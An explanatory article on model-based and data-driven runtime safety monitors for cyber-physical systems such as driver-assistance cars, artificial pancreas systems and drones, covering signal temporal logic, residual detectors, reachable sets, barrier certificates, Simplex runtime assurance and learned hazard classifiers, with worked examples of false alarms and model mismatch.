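# Model-based and data-driven safety monitors for cyber-physical systems, and what happens when the model is wrong

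## What does a safety monitor do, and in what ways can it be built?

A safety monitor is a program, sometimes with its own hardware, that watches a physical system while it runs and raises an alarm or triggers a protective action when danger is near. Cyber-physical systems are physical processes that software controls through sensors and actuators (the motors, valves, pumps and brakes that act on the world). Examples include cars with adaptive cruise control, insulin pumps, drones and power grids. According to the *cyber physical systems* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the computational and physical parts together define how such a system behaves. Reading the code alone therefore cannot show whether the system is safe. For example, a braking command that stops a car in time on a dry road may not stop it in time on ice.

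Engineers try to establish safety in advance through testing and mathematical proof. A complete proof is often infeasible for a complicated system in an uncertain environment, as Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*. Even a system that has been proved correct can fail if the proof's assumptions stop holding. A monitor has a smaller task because it judges only the current run.

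### Where the monitor sits

In a control loop, sensors measure the physical process, the controller estimates the state of the process from those readings and picks a command, and actuators carry out the command, which changes the process. In *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues design a monitor that reads the controller's incoming sensor values and outgoing commands, without needing access to its internals. They tried this on a driver-assistance system and on two artificial pancreas systems, in which a controller reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose of an insulin pump. They recommend putting the monitor as late in the chain as possible, for instance inside the pump, so that it can catch a bad command whatever caused it. They also want the monitor's logic to be simpler than the controller's, so that people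 can verify it.

A safety monitor can detect a violation, predict one, or intervene. In a car, it might report that the gap to the vehicle ahead is already too small, warn while there is still room, or change what the car does. Detecting or predicting violations without intervening is called runtime verification, and intervening is called runtime enforcement. If the monitor intervenes by handing control to a simpler, trusted controller, the design is called runtime assurance.

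Sarwar and colleagues give an example of a monitor that intervenes. A car starts 95 m behind another that drives at a constant 50 km/h, and the gap must stay above 10 m. A faulty controller keeps commanding acceleration and would break this rule without intervention. Their enforcer delays the first acceleration command from 1.0 s to 1.29 s, when the gap has grown enough to allow it. At 5.22 s it inserts a cruise command that the controller did not issue. It suppresses another acceleration command at 9 s and inserts a deceleration command at about 10.67 s. The gap stays above 10 m throughout. A monitor that only detects violations could not do this, because it would report the violation too late for these corrections.

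### What counts as unsafe, and what will happen next

A monitor that warns when a car is going to come too close needs a definition of "too close", called the specification, and a way to predict where the car is heading, called the model. The two are easy to confuse, but either can be wrong when the other is right. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines them separately and illustrates the difference with an autonomous plane approaching a runway that has vehicles on it. The specification is a minimum distance between the plane and the vehicles. The model describes how the vehicles are likely to move and how reliably the plane's cameras locate them.

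Plain English is too loose for a specification that a machine has to check, so engineers often write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals that change over time. The rule "the gap to the car ahead always stays above 2 m" becomes

G (gap > 2)

where G stands for "globally", that is, at every moment of the run. STL can return a number as well as a yes or no. This robustness value measures how far the run was from the boundary between satisfying the rule and breaking it. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, a paper on a software library that builds monitors from STL formulas, give the rules of calculation. A comparison such as gap > 2 has the margin gap − 2. "Not" flips the sign, "or" takes the larger of two margins, and "always" takes the smallest margin over the period. For the car, then,

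robustness = the minimum over all times t of (gap(t) − 2).

Suppose the gap over a short run measures 9.0, 5.5, 3.1, 2.4 and 4.0 m. The margins are 7.0, 3.5, 1.1, 0.4 and 2.0 m, and the robustness value is the smallest of these, +0.4 m. If the fourth reading had been 1.7 m, the value would have been −0.3 m. A positive value means the run satisfied the rule, a negative value means it broke the rule, and zero is inconclusive (*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, 2026). The value also shows how close a run came to breaking the rule, which a verdict of "satisfied" does not. In one example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, two signals have to stay at or below 1.1. One passes with a robustness of only +0.048, and the other fails with −0.198.

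During a run, the smallest margin so far is only an upper limit on the final value, because the next reading may be worse. A monitor can therefore report a violation of an "always" rule as soon as it happens, but it can't confirm that the rule was satisfied until the run ends. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, worked out what a monitor can report about such partial runs. Rules about the near future are also difficult because they depend on readings the monitor doesn't have yet. If a grant must follow every request within five seconds, the simplest solution, which the RTAMT library uses, is to postpone the verdict until the five seconds are over. This works for keeping a log, but a delayed verdict is of little use for preventing a crash.

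An STL formula applied to measured signals can therefore detect a violation but not predict one. The simplest way to predict one is to add a model. Suppose the gap to the car ahead is 12 m and shrinking at 5 m/s. A model that holds the closing speed constant predicts that the gap will reach the 2 m limit in 2.0 seconds. A model in which the car ahead is also braking at 6 m/s² predicts about 1.2 seconds. The specification is the same in both cases, but the second model leaves about 40% less time to respond.

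### From equations to learned rules

Engineers can write either ingredient by hand or derive it from data. A model-based monitor uses an explicit model of how the system behaves, such as the equation for the closing gap, to make its decisions. A data-driven monitor, also called a learned monitor, applies a decision rule that an algorithm extracted from recorded or simulated runs. For example, a neural network might take the last second of speeds and distances and output the probability of a hazard soon after, without computing a trajectory.

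Many monitors fall between these two extremes. Zhou and colleagues have people write the form of each rule, then use data to set the numbers. Under one of their rules for the artificial pancreas, keeping the insulin dose unchanged is unsafe when the patient's blood glucose is below target and falling while the insulin still active in the body is above a threshold and rising. They derive the threshold from simulated runs with injected faults. Skurka and colleagues write down the states a system can be in and the transitions that physics allows, learn a range for the probability of each transition, and then reason about the resulting model much as they would about a hand-built one.

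| Monitor | What people write | What the data supply |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from equations of motion | The specification and the equations | At most some measured constants |
| Rules with learned thresholds (Zhou and colleagues) | The form of each rule | The thresholds |
| Learned probabilistic model (Skurka and colleagues) | The specification, the states and the possible transitions | Ranges for the transition probabilities |
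| Classifier trained on labelled runs | The definition of a hazardous run | The decision rule |

The learned classifier in the last row still depends on a specification, because somebody has to decide which training runs count as hazardous. That specification is harder to inspect because it is implicit in the labels. For example, to train and test monitors for an artificial pancreas, Zhou and colleagues labelled an hour of glucose readings as hazardous when a standard medical risk index passed a fixed threshold and kept rising.

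Both ends of the range have known weaknesses. Accurate models are hard to obtain, especially when the process involves human bodies or drivers, and Zhou and colleagues note that simple linear models often cause false alarms. Classifiers need a lot of data, tend to do badly on rare cases, and make decisions that are hard to explain. Both research groups that make these criticisms argue for something in the middle, so they have a reason to stress the weaknesses of each end. But the underlying problem, that models can be wrong, doesn't depend on their preferences. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) starts from the position that all models are "wrong", whether an expert wrote them or an algorithm learned them, and that a verification result is only as good as the model it relies on.

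### Wrong alarms, missing alarms and late ones

A safety monitor can raise a false alarm when there is no danger or miss a real hazard, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The kind of monitor Skurka and colleagues describe estimates the risk of a violation and raises an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering that threshold catches more hazards but also causes more false alarms.

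A correct alarm can also be useless if it comes too late. Reaction time is the time between the alarm and the moment the hazard would occur, and it is negative when the alarm comes after the hazard. How much reaction time a monitor can provide depends mostly on the physics of the system. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the average time from the start of a fault to the resulting hazard was about 3 hours for one artificial pancreas, because insulin acts slowly, and 6.4 seconds for the car. A warning that takes ten seconds to compute would be early enough for the patient but too late for the driver.

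The definitions don't fully settle how to count the errors. Zhou and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it comes within a set tolerance window before the hazard, so widening the window can turn a false alarm into a correct one. Errors are also harder to count when the monitor intervenes. If it brakes and no collision follows, the alarm was not necessarily false, because braking may have prevented the collision. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, makes the same point.

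Rarity does more damage than any of this. Divide a system's operation into short windows and suppose that one window in 10,000 is hazardous. Take a monitor that raises an alarm in 99% of the hazardous windows and in only 1% of the safe ones. Out of a million windows, 100 are hazardous and 99 of those set off the alarm. The other 999,900 are safe, and 9,999 of them set it off too. That makes 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real, or just under 1%. In symbols, with H for hazard and A for alarm,

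P(H | A) = P(H) P(A | H) / [P(H) P(A | H) + P(not H) P(A | not H)] = 0.0098.

If a car's monitor checks once a second, 10,000 windows cover a little under three hours of driving, with about a hundred false alarms and one real hazard.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same numbers for a medical test, then applies the arithmetic to software that looks for computer break-ins. It finds that the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. With intrusions in 2 out of every 100,000 events and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless ones, a perfect detector's alarms are right 66% of the time. Cutting its detection rate to 70% lowers that only to about 58%. In the car example, a monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, instead of 1%, for half its alarms to be real. The paper also cites studies of plant operators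 suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its alerts are false.

Real services show the same skew. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large security operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites earlier work with false alert rates of 0.86 to 0.99 in hospital patient monitoring.

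Test results can hide the problem because researchers deliberately put hazards into their tests. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, between 34% and 40% of the simulated runs with an injected fault ended in a hazard. At that rate, about 98% of the 99%-and-1% monitor's alarms would be correct. Only the share of hazardous cases has changed, not the monitor's two error rates, so precision measured in such a test is a poor guide to precision on the road.

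How many false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm sets in motion. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, put a number on this for simulated robot arms whose monitors stop a task that seems to be failing and start it again. If p is the share of runs that fail, stopping pays off only while the false-alarm rate stays below

p / (1 − p) × (average cost saved per failing run) / (extra cost of a false alarm).

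In one setting, where a failure wastes time but hurts nobody, an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs before it became worse than never intervening. The real monitors passed on ordinary measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but they outperformed never intervening in 0 of 15. The false-alarm limit is specific to that setting. In driving, a collision does far more harm than unnecessary braking, so more false alarms are acceptable, although too many may lead the driver to switch the system off.

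### How the model and the world come apart

All the error rates above apply to a monitor under its test conditions. Model mismatch, meaning any difference between the model used to design or check a monitor and the system in operation, takes several forms and can change these rates without any visible sign.

The simplest model error is a wrong parameter. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small vehicle steering among ten round obstacles. A learned controller proposed commands, and a safety shield (a monitor that corrects unsafe commands before they take effect) kept the distance to each obstacle larger than the braking distance mv²/(2F), where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. If worn brakes halve F, the true braking distance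 doubles, but the shield still uses the old one. When mass and braking force changed without an update to the shield, collisions occurred, mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle. Giving the shield the correct values eliminated collisions across the whole range tested. Underestimating the braking force is safe but restricts the vehicle more than necessary. When the brakes were stronger than the shield assumed, correcting the value let the vehicle reach its goal more often.

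Sometimes the model lacks the relevant mechanism. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of how simulators differ from real robots, gives the battery as an example. The torque a motor can deliver falls with the supply voltage, and the voltage falls with load, age and temperature, but simulators rarely include any of this. A robot on a low battery therefore has less force available than its model predicts. Adjusting the mass or friction will not properly fix the error, because the model has no term for the battery.

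The environment can change even when the machine does not. In the car-following example from Sarwar and colleagues, the vehicle ahead holds 50 km/h throughout. A real driver may brake for a pedestrian, making a prediction from a moment earlier too optimistic. Learned monitors have the same problem when the situations they meet in operation differ from those in their training data, which is called distribution shift.

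Sensor error can corrupt a monitor's input even when its calculation is sound. If a radar reads half a metre too long, a true gap of 1.8 m appears as 2.3 m, and the robustness value is +0.3 m instead of −0.2 m. Zhou and colleagues assume that other safeguards protect the sensor data before it reaches the monitor. This is reasonable, but their results depend on those safeguards working.

A monitor with an incomplete specification can miss a hazard even when its model and sensors are perfect. For example, a car that brakes to a standstill on an open motorway, with only a distant vehicle ahead, satisfies G (gap > 2) by a wide margin, so a monitor with only that formula would raise no alarm. Zhou and colleagues list this kind of stop as a separate hazard, because the car behind may run into the stopped car, and they wrote separate rules to catch it.

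## How does a monitor built from a model decide that danger is near?

A monitor can use a model's predictions in two ways. It can compare a prediction with the next sensor reading to check whether the system still behaves as expected, or it can predict further ahead to check whether the system is heading into an unsafe state.

### Comparing the prediction with the reading

A residual is the difference between a measurement and its predicted value. Ahmed and Zhou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, derive the prediction for a tank in a water-treatment plant. The volume of water changes by what flows in minus what flows out, so the level h changes at the rate

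dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / (cross-sectional area of the tank).

The design documents give the tank's area, and the commands to the valve and the pump show which flows are on. If 1.5 litres a second flow into a tank with an area of 1.5 m² and nothing flows out, the level should rise by 1 mm every second.

Sensor readings are noisy, so the monitor keeps a running estimate of the state and corrects it with each reading. Hashemi and Ruths (2019), in *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise*, set out the standard version for linear systems. Write x̂ for the estimated state, u for the command and y for the reading. Each cycle then has four steps:

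1. Predict the reading, C x̂, where the matrix C describes what the sensors measure.
2. Compute the residual, r = y − C x̂.
3. Turn it into a single number, z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r, where Σ is the covariance of the residual in normal operation. With one sensor this is just r²/σ², the squared residual in units of its usual spread. Raise an alarm if z is above a threshold c.
4. Update the estimate to F x̂ + G u + L r. The matrices F and G describe how the state evolves and how commands affect it, and the gain L determines how far the estimate moves towards the reading.

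If the noise is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero, z follows a chi-squared distribution. The designer can then choose a false-alarm rate f and calculate the threshold for p sensors:

c = 2 P⁻¹(1 − f, p/2),

where P⁻¹ is the inverse of the regularised lower incomplete gamma function, which statistics software provides. For one sensor and f = 1%, c is about 6.63. If the residual normally has a standard deviation of 2 mm, the alarm goes off when the reading and the prediction differ by more than about 5.2 mm.

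At one reading a second, a rate of 1% means 36 false alarms an hour. Cutting that to one a day requires raising the limit to about 8.8 mm, but a fault that suddenly shifts the reading by 6 mm then has only an 8% chance of setting off an immediate alarm, down from 66% under the first limit.

The fourth step also creates a blind spot. If L is 0.5 for the tank and there is no noise, a sensor that suddenly reads 6 mm too high produces a residual of 6 mm, then 3 mm, then 1.5 mm, because the estimate moves towards the false readings. With the same settings, a sensor that drifts by 1 mm a second never produces a residual above 2 mm. After 100 seconds it is wrong by 10 cm, and the monitor has raised no alarm. Engineers often take L from the Kalman filter, which minimizes the average estimation error, but *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) identifies several cases in which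 that is not the best choice for detecting faults.

The chi-squared threshold formula assumes Gaussian noise. Hashemi and Ruths give an example in which the sensor noise has several peaks. At a threshold of 0.75 (far too low for real use), the formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 39%, but the rate in their simulation was 48.4%. Their own method, which represents the noise as a mixture of Gaussians, predicted 47.8%. It still assumes that the estimator has a perfect model of the system. Engineers often compensate for an imperfect model by assuming more noise, but Hashemi and Ruths point out that this makes the detector less sensitive.

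Even a perfect residual test detects departures from the model, which are not the same as danger. If a controller leaves the inlet valve open and the pump off, the water rises as predicted and the residual stays near zero until the tank overflows.

### The last point at which braking works

To detect danger, the monitor has to run the model forward. Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take hold 0.5 s after the alarm and then slow the car by 8 m/s². With speed v, delay t and deceleration a,

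stopping distance = v t + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 m.

The alarm must therefore sound when the obstacle is at least 35 m away. At 35 m, the car is still 1.75 s from impact at its current speed, and nothing looks wrong yet. If the alarm sounds a quarter of a second later, at 30 m, the car hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s (32 km/h). A monitor that only checked whether the gap was above 2 m would raise the alarm a tenth of a second before impact.

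This calculation assumes that the monitor has exact values for the speed, distance and delay, and that the brakes deliver exactly 8 m/s². If the speed could be anywhere between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s, the stopping distance could be as much as 36.5 m. If the distance reading can also be off by half a metre, the monitor has to raise the alarm at a measured distance of 37 m.

### Following every possible future

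A reachable set extends this worst-case reasoning to any system with a model. It contains all the states the system could enter within a given time. Let f be the model, W the set of disturbances that could occur, and R(t) the set of states the system could be in at time t. Then

R(t+1) = { f(x, w) : x in R(t), w in W }.

The monitor computes the set R for each step up to a horizon and raises an alarm if any of these sets overlaps the unsafe region. If none does, the system cannot become unsafe within the horizon, provided f is correct and the disturbances stay inside W.

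The prediction horizon must be long enough to leave time for a response. If the model assumes that the car keeps its speed and the monitor predicts only 1 s ahead, the reachable set doesn't touch the obstacle until the gap is down to 20 m, which is too late. The horizon must be at least 1.75 s. Alternatively, the monitor can predict where the car would stop if it braked now, and raise the alarm when the set of possible stopping points comes close to the obstacle.

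Exact reachable sets usually take a lot of computation, so monitors use a larger set with a simpler shape that is certain to contain the exact one. If the larger set does not overlap the unsafe region, neither does the exact set. If the larger set does overlap it, *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) concludes only that the system may become unsafe, because the overlap may lie entirely outside the exact set, which is how loose sets cause false alarms.

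The slack can build up quickly. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45° at each step. The monitor turns its current box by the same angle, then encloses the result in a new upright box about 1.4 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. This problem is known as the wrapping effect. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) discusses it and ways to reduce it. One way is to replace the box with a curved polynomial shape and an error interval, which follows the true set more closely but takes more computation.

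A monitor also has to compute the set of reachable states by the next control cycle for the result to be useful. The algorithm in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) starts with a rough estimate of the set and refines it for as long as time allows. Whenever it stops, the estimate still contains every reachable state, so running out of time leads to false alarms rather than missed hazards.

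The set can also include uncertainty about the model itself. *MoULDyS* (2024), a tool for linear systems, computes one set for the nominal model and another for the effect of its uncertainties, then adds the two. *Offline and online energy-efficient monitoring of scattered uncertain logs* (2022) uses reachable sets to save energy. Its monitor predicts one step ahead and takes a sensor sample only if the predicted set touches the unsafe region. It reports a violation only if the sample confirms one.

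### Bounding the probability of harm

A reachable set includes the effects of a one-in-a-billion gust of wind as well as those of a light breeze, without regard to how likely each is. If the noise is Gaussian, it has no upper limit, so almost every state is reachable and the alarm would sound constantly. For systems like this, a monitor can instead bound the probability of harm.

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state x. In the form given by Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, it has to satisfy three conditions:

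1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every state.
2. B(x) ≥ 1 for every state outside the safe set.
3. E[B(next state) | current state x] ≤ B(x), so on average B does not rise from one step to the next. (For this condition, a run that leaves the safe set stops where it is.)

If such a function exists, then for a system that starts in state x₀,

P(the system stays safe forever) ≥ 1 − B(x₀).

Let q be the probability of ever leaving the safe set. Runs that leave end with B at 1 or more, and all other runs have B at 0 or more, so the average of B must eventually be at least q. That average starts at B(x₀) and cannot rise, so q is at most B(x₀).

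For example, suppose a drone hovers near a wall. Each second, a gust pushes it 1 m towards the wall with probability 0.3, or its controller moves it 1 m away with probability 0.7. The function B(d) = (3/7)^d, where d is the distance to the wall in metres, meets all three conditions. It equals 1 at the wall, and its expected value after one step is

0.3 × (3/7)^(d−1) + 0.7 × (3/7)^(d+1) = (3/7)^d,

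exactly what it was before. At 5 m, B is 0.014, so the drone will avoid the wall forever with a probability of at least 98.6%. The bound applies afresh from whatever state the drone is in now, so a monitor only has to evaluate B as the drone moves. If the acceptable risk is 5%, the alarm goes off when the drone comes within 3 m, where B is 0.079. At 4 m it is still only 0.034.

In this example the bound equals the true probability, but in others it can be extremely loose. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) describes a system whose state starts between 2 and 2.3, roughly halves at each step with a little noise, and must avoid the band from 1.6 to 1.9. The first step takes the state to about 1.0 to 1.15, past the band. Landing in the band would take noise of at least nine standard deviations, so the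 system is almost perfectly safe. Yet the best degree-three polynomial certificate a solver found guarantees only a 0.6% probability of safety. Degree six raises this to 10.8% and degree ten to 38.9%. A poor bound may therefore result from the type of function the engineers searched, and a monitor that relied on it would raise alarms about a safe system.

According to the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), infinite-time guarantees of this kind assume that the system is stable and that the noise vanishes at its resting point. Persistent noise will eventually push many real systems out of their safe set. A weaker condition lets B rise by up to a small amount b per step on average. The probability of harm within N steps is then at most B(x₀) + bN, a bound that grows with N and is uninformative once it reaches 1.

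In *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, Feng, An and Xu (2025) address the case where readings show only that the state was in a certain region at a certain time. They compute an upper bound p on the probability that these observations occur and the system later becomes unsafe, and a lower bound q on the probability that the observations occur. Given the observations, the probability of staying safe is then at least 1 − p/q. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, this lower bound is 98%. If the observations were unlikely and q is only 0.02, the same p guarantees just 50%.

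All of these bounds are guarantees about the model. Feng and colleagues assume that the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbances are known. Cao and colleagues stress that a certificate can become invalid when the real dynamics differ from the model. The drone's certificate would become invalid if gusts became more frequent and the third condition no longer held.

### When the monitor cannot see the state

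Sometimes the sensor readings don't show which state the system is in, even roughly. A hidden Markov model handles this case with a list of states, the probability of moving from each state to every other, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The monitor receives only the readings and maintains a belief, which is a probability for every state.

When a new reading z arrives, the monitor updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

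new belief(s′) ∝ P(z | s′) × Σₛ belief(s) × P(s → s′).

The sum predicts where the system has moved, and the first factor gives more weight to states that make the reading likely. The monitor then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This procedure is called forward filtering.

Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to a plane that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may be crossing the runway. The vehicle is known to start on the right. In the next step it stays there or moves to the middle, each with probability 1/2. The plane's camera then reports "middle", which it does with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is in the middle and 1/3 if it is still on the right. The weights are 1/2 × 3/4 = 9/24 and 1/2 × 1/3 = 4/24, so the belief is 9/13 for the middle and 4/13 for the right.

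To get from a belief to an alarm, the monitor needs the risk of each state, for instance the probability of a crash within the next H steps, which it can calculate from the model. The overall risk is the average weighted by belief:

risk = Σₛ belief(s) × risk(s).

Suppose the risk is 0.30 with the vehicle in the middle and 0.02 with the vehicle on the right. The overall risk is then 9/13 × 0.30 + 4/13 × 0.02 = 0.21. If the alarm threshold is 0.1, the plane should abort the landing. If the plane has time for one more camera reading and that reading is "left", the belief that the vehicle has crossed rises above 99% and the risk falls again.

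Some events, such as a driver's decision to wait or cross, may be too unpredictable for the model to assign them a probability. Junges and colleagues leave such choices open and have the monitor assume the sequence of choices that makes the risk highest. This is cautious, but the monitor has to track many beliefs at once, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Dropping the less likely states to reduce this work is unsafe. In one of their examples, setting a state's probability of 1/4 to zero makes the next reading appear impossible. They instead unroll the model along the observed readings and solve for the worst case directly, which takes polynomial time. Skurka and colleagues, whose models give a range for each transition probability, use the same unrolling method and deliberately overestimate the risk.

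Calculating the risk for one sequence of readings is much easier than checking a monitor against every possible sequence. According to *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025), even approximating the risk of the most dangerous sequence is intractable in general.

### Handing over while recovery is still possible

An alarm prevents harm only if something acts on it. The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but isn't fully verified, a simpler fallback controller, and a decision module that switches between them. The advanced controller could be a neural network or a human pilot.

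Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish between states that are allowed and states from which the system can stay safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, so its state is allowed, but a crash is inevitable. For the car in the braking example, every gap above zero is allowed. The recoverable states are those with

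gap ≥ 0.5 v + v²/16,

which at 20 m/s is 35 m. Switching at the edge of the allowed states would be useless.

Even the edge of the recoverable states is slightly too late, because the decision module works in steps. Suppose it checks the car ten times a second. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 m between checks. If the gap is 36 m at one check, it will be 34 m at the next, so the module has to switch now, although the car could still wait a little longer. Hobbs and colleagues give the procedure:

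1. Take the command that the advanced controller wants to send.
2. Use the model to predict the state one step later under that command.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, let the command through. Otherwise send the fallback's command.

At a steady 20 m/s, this rule switches at the first check where the gap is below 37 m. If the advanced controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car will be both closer and faster at the next check, so the limit rises to 37.9 m. A cruder rule, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes as common, skips the prediction and shrinks the recoverable set by the largest change that could occur in one step.

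The guarantee follows by induction. If the system is in a recoverable state, the fallback can keep it in a recoverable state, and the module lets through only commands that also do so. The system therefore never leaves the recoverable set, whatever the advanced controller does. Engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof.

Finding the recoverable set is the hard part. Jäger and colleagues point out that overestimating it is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the module switch too early and wastes the advanced controller's abilities. For simple systems, engineers can calculate the set in advance. For complicated ones, the module can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that it reaches a known safe condition, such as a car at rest, without breaking a rule on the way. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation copes better with changing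 surroundings, but that long simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors. With simulation, the fallback also does not have to find a safe manoeuvre every time, because the system can finish the last one that passed the check.

Jäger and colleagues combine the two approaches for a wheeled robot that follows a path. They calculate recoverable sets in advance for several fallback controllers and conditions, then assemble the relevant ones while the robot runs. The decision module takes 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than 10% of the control period. They tested it in simulation and on a physical robot.

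Whether a monitor intervenes too early depends partly on the people using it. In a 1995 study for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, pilots flew towards the ground and began an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

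The module also needs a rule for handing control back. If it does so as soon as the state is recoverable again, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which can wear out the actuators. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the fallback active for a minimum time so that the system can settle. Some designs change the advanced controller's command as little as safety requires instead of switching controllers. This is smoother, but the module has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and Jäger and colleagues warn that for some systems it may not find a solution in time.

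The induction argument also assumes that the decision module and the fallback run correctly in every cycle. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that this protection is lost if the operating system shared by all three crashes and stops the fallback.

A less obvious gap opens when the module's check is statistical and the advanced controller can try again after a rejection. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a check that wrongly accepts an unsafe action with probability α. If the controller proposes k unsafe actions in turn and the errors are independent, the probability that one gets through is

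1 − (1 − α)^k.

With α = 5%, the chance that the monitor accepts at least one unsafe action is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. This can happen even if the controller isn't malicious, because many planners generate a new proposal after a rejection. Wan and colleagues prove that the guarantee is independent of the controller only if α is the probability that the whole set of accepted actions contains any unsafe action.

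Finally, the recoverable set protects only what the specification covers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) reports simulated driving tests in which a faulty planner skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up its travel budget, often without driving dangerously. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission in 44% of those runs, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission was still achievable raised the completion rate to 73%.

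## How does a monitor learned from data decide?

Every monitor in the previous section needs a hand-written model of the system. Nobody can write an accurate one for a patient's metabolism or a robot hand folding a towel, but engineers can record or simulate many runs of both and train a monitor on them. What that monitor can detect depends largely on what it was trained to predict.

| Design | Input during operation | Training target | Condition for an alarm |
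|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard classifier | Recent readings and the latest command | Whether a hazard followed | The probability of a hazard is high |
| Model of normal behaviour | Recent readings | The next readings, or the same readings after compression | The error is large |
| Robustness predictor | The run so far | The rest of the run, or its robustness value | The predicted value is no larger than an error margin |

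### Learning from runs that ended in a hazard

A hazard classifier turns the current situation into a probability that a hazard will follow. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, trained a decision tree and two neural networks for this purpose. The tree and the simpler network received the patient's state at one moment and the insulin command that the controller had just issued. The other network received the last 30 minutes of both, in six steps of five minutes. The output in each case was

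P(a hazard occurs between now and the end of the run | state, command).

Training a classifier requires many examples with known outcomes. Nobody can give real patients thousands of dangerous insulin doses, so the researchers used two simulators with ten virtual patients each and injected faults into the controller's software. A fault might set a variable to zero or to its maximum, freeze it, or add an error to it. The simulations covered 882 faults per patient, ran for about 12 hours each and produced 2.6 million samples. The virtual patients did not eat or exercise during the runs, so the training data had no examples of either.

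The labels came from the medical risk index described earlier, which averages the function

risk(g) = 10 × (1.509 × [(ln g)^1.084 − 5.381])²,

where g is the blood glucose in mg/dL. The risk is zero near 112 mg/dL and grows in both directions. The thresholds for the average were 5 on the low side and 9 on the high side, which for constant readings would correspond to about 77 and 187 mg/dL.

Faults did not always lead to hazards, so labelling every run with a fault as hazardous, though easier, would have been wrong. On one simulator, the share of faults that led to a hazard ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% across patients. In 7.1% of the hazardous runs, the hazard came before the fault.

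The time window used for labelling also affects what the monitor learns. Zhou and colleagues labelled a sample positive if a hazard occurred at any later point in the run. If a fault starts in hour 4 and causes a hazard in hour 7, the samples from hour 1 are labelled positive although nothing is wrong yet, while identical samples from a safe run are labelled negative. A classifier cannot tell these samples apart, so the best it can do is output the share of similar runs that ended in a hazard. More than a third of these simulated runs did, so the output for a healthy patient with a working controller would be around a third, far above the real risk. A shorter window, such as the next hour, reduces this problem, but then the classifier isn't trained to recognise hazards that develop more slowly.

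A single probability also doesn't show which hazard is coming, even though too much insulin and too little require opposite corrections. When the researchers retrained their classifiers to distinguish the two, the rate of missed hazards rose by at least 14.3%.

Simulated patients differ from real ones. To narrow the gap, *KnowSafe* (2023), a later project on the same kind of system, also trained and tested its glucose predictor on recordings from two clinical data sets. These recordings help predict glucose, but they don't replace the thousands of injected faults that a classifier uses to learn about hazards.

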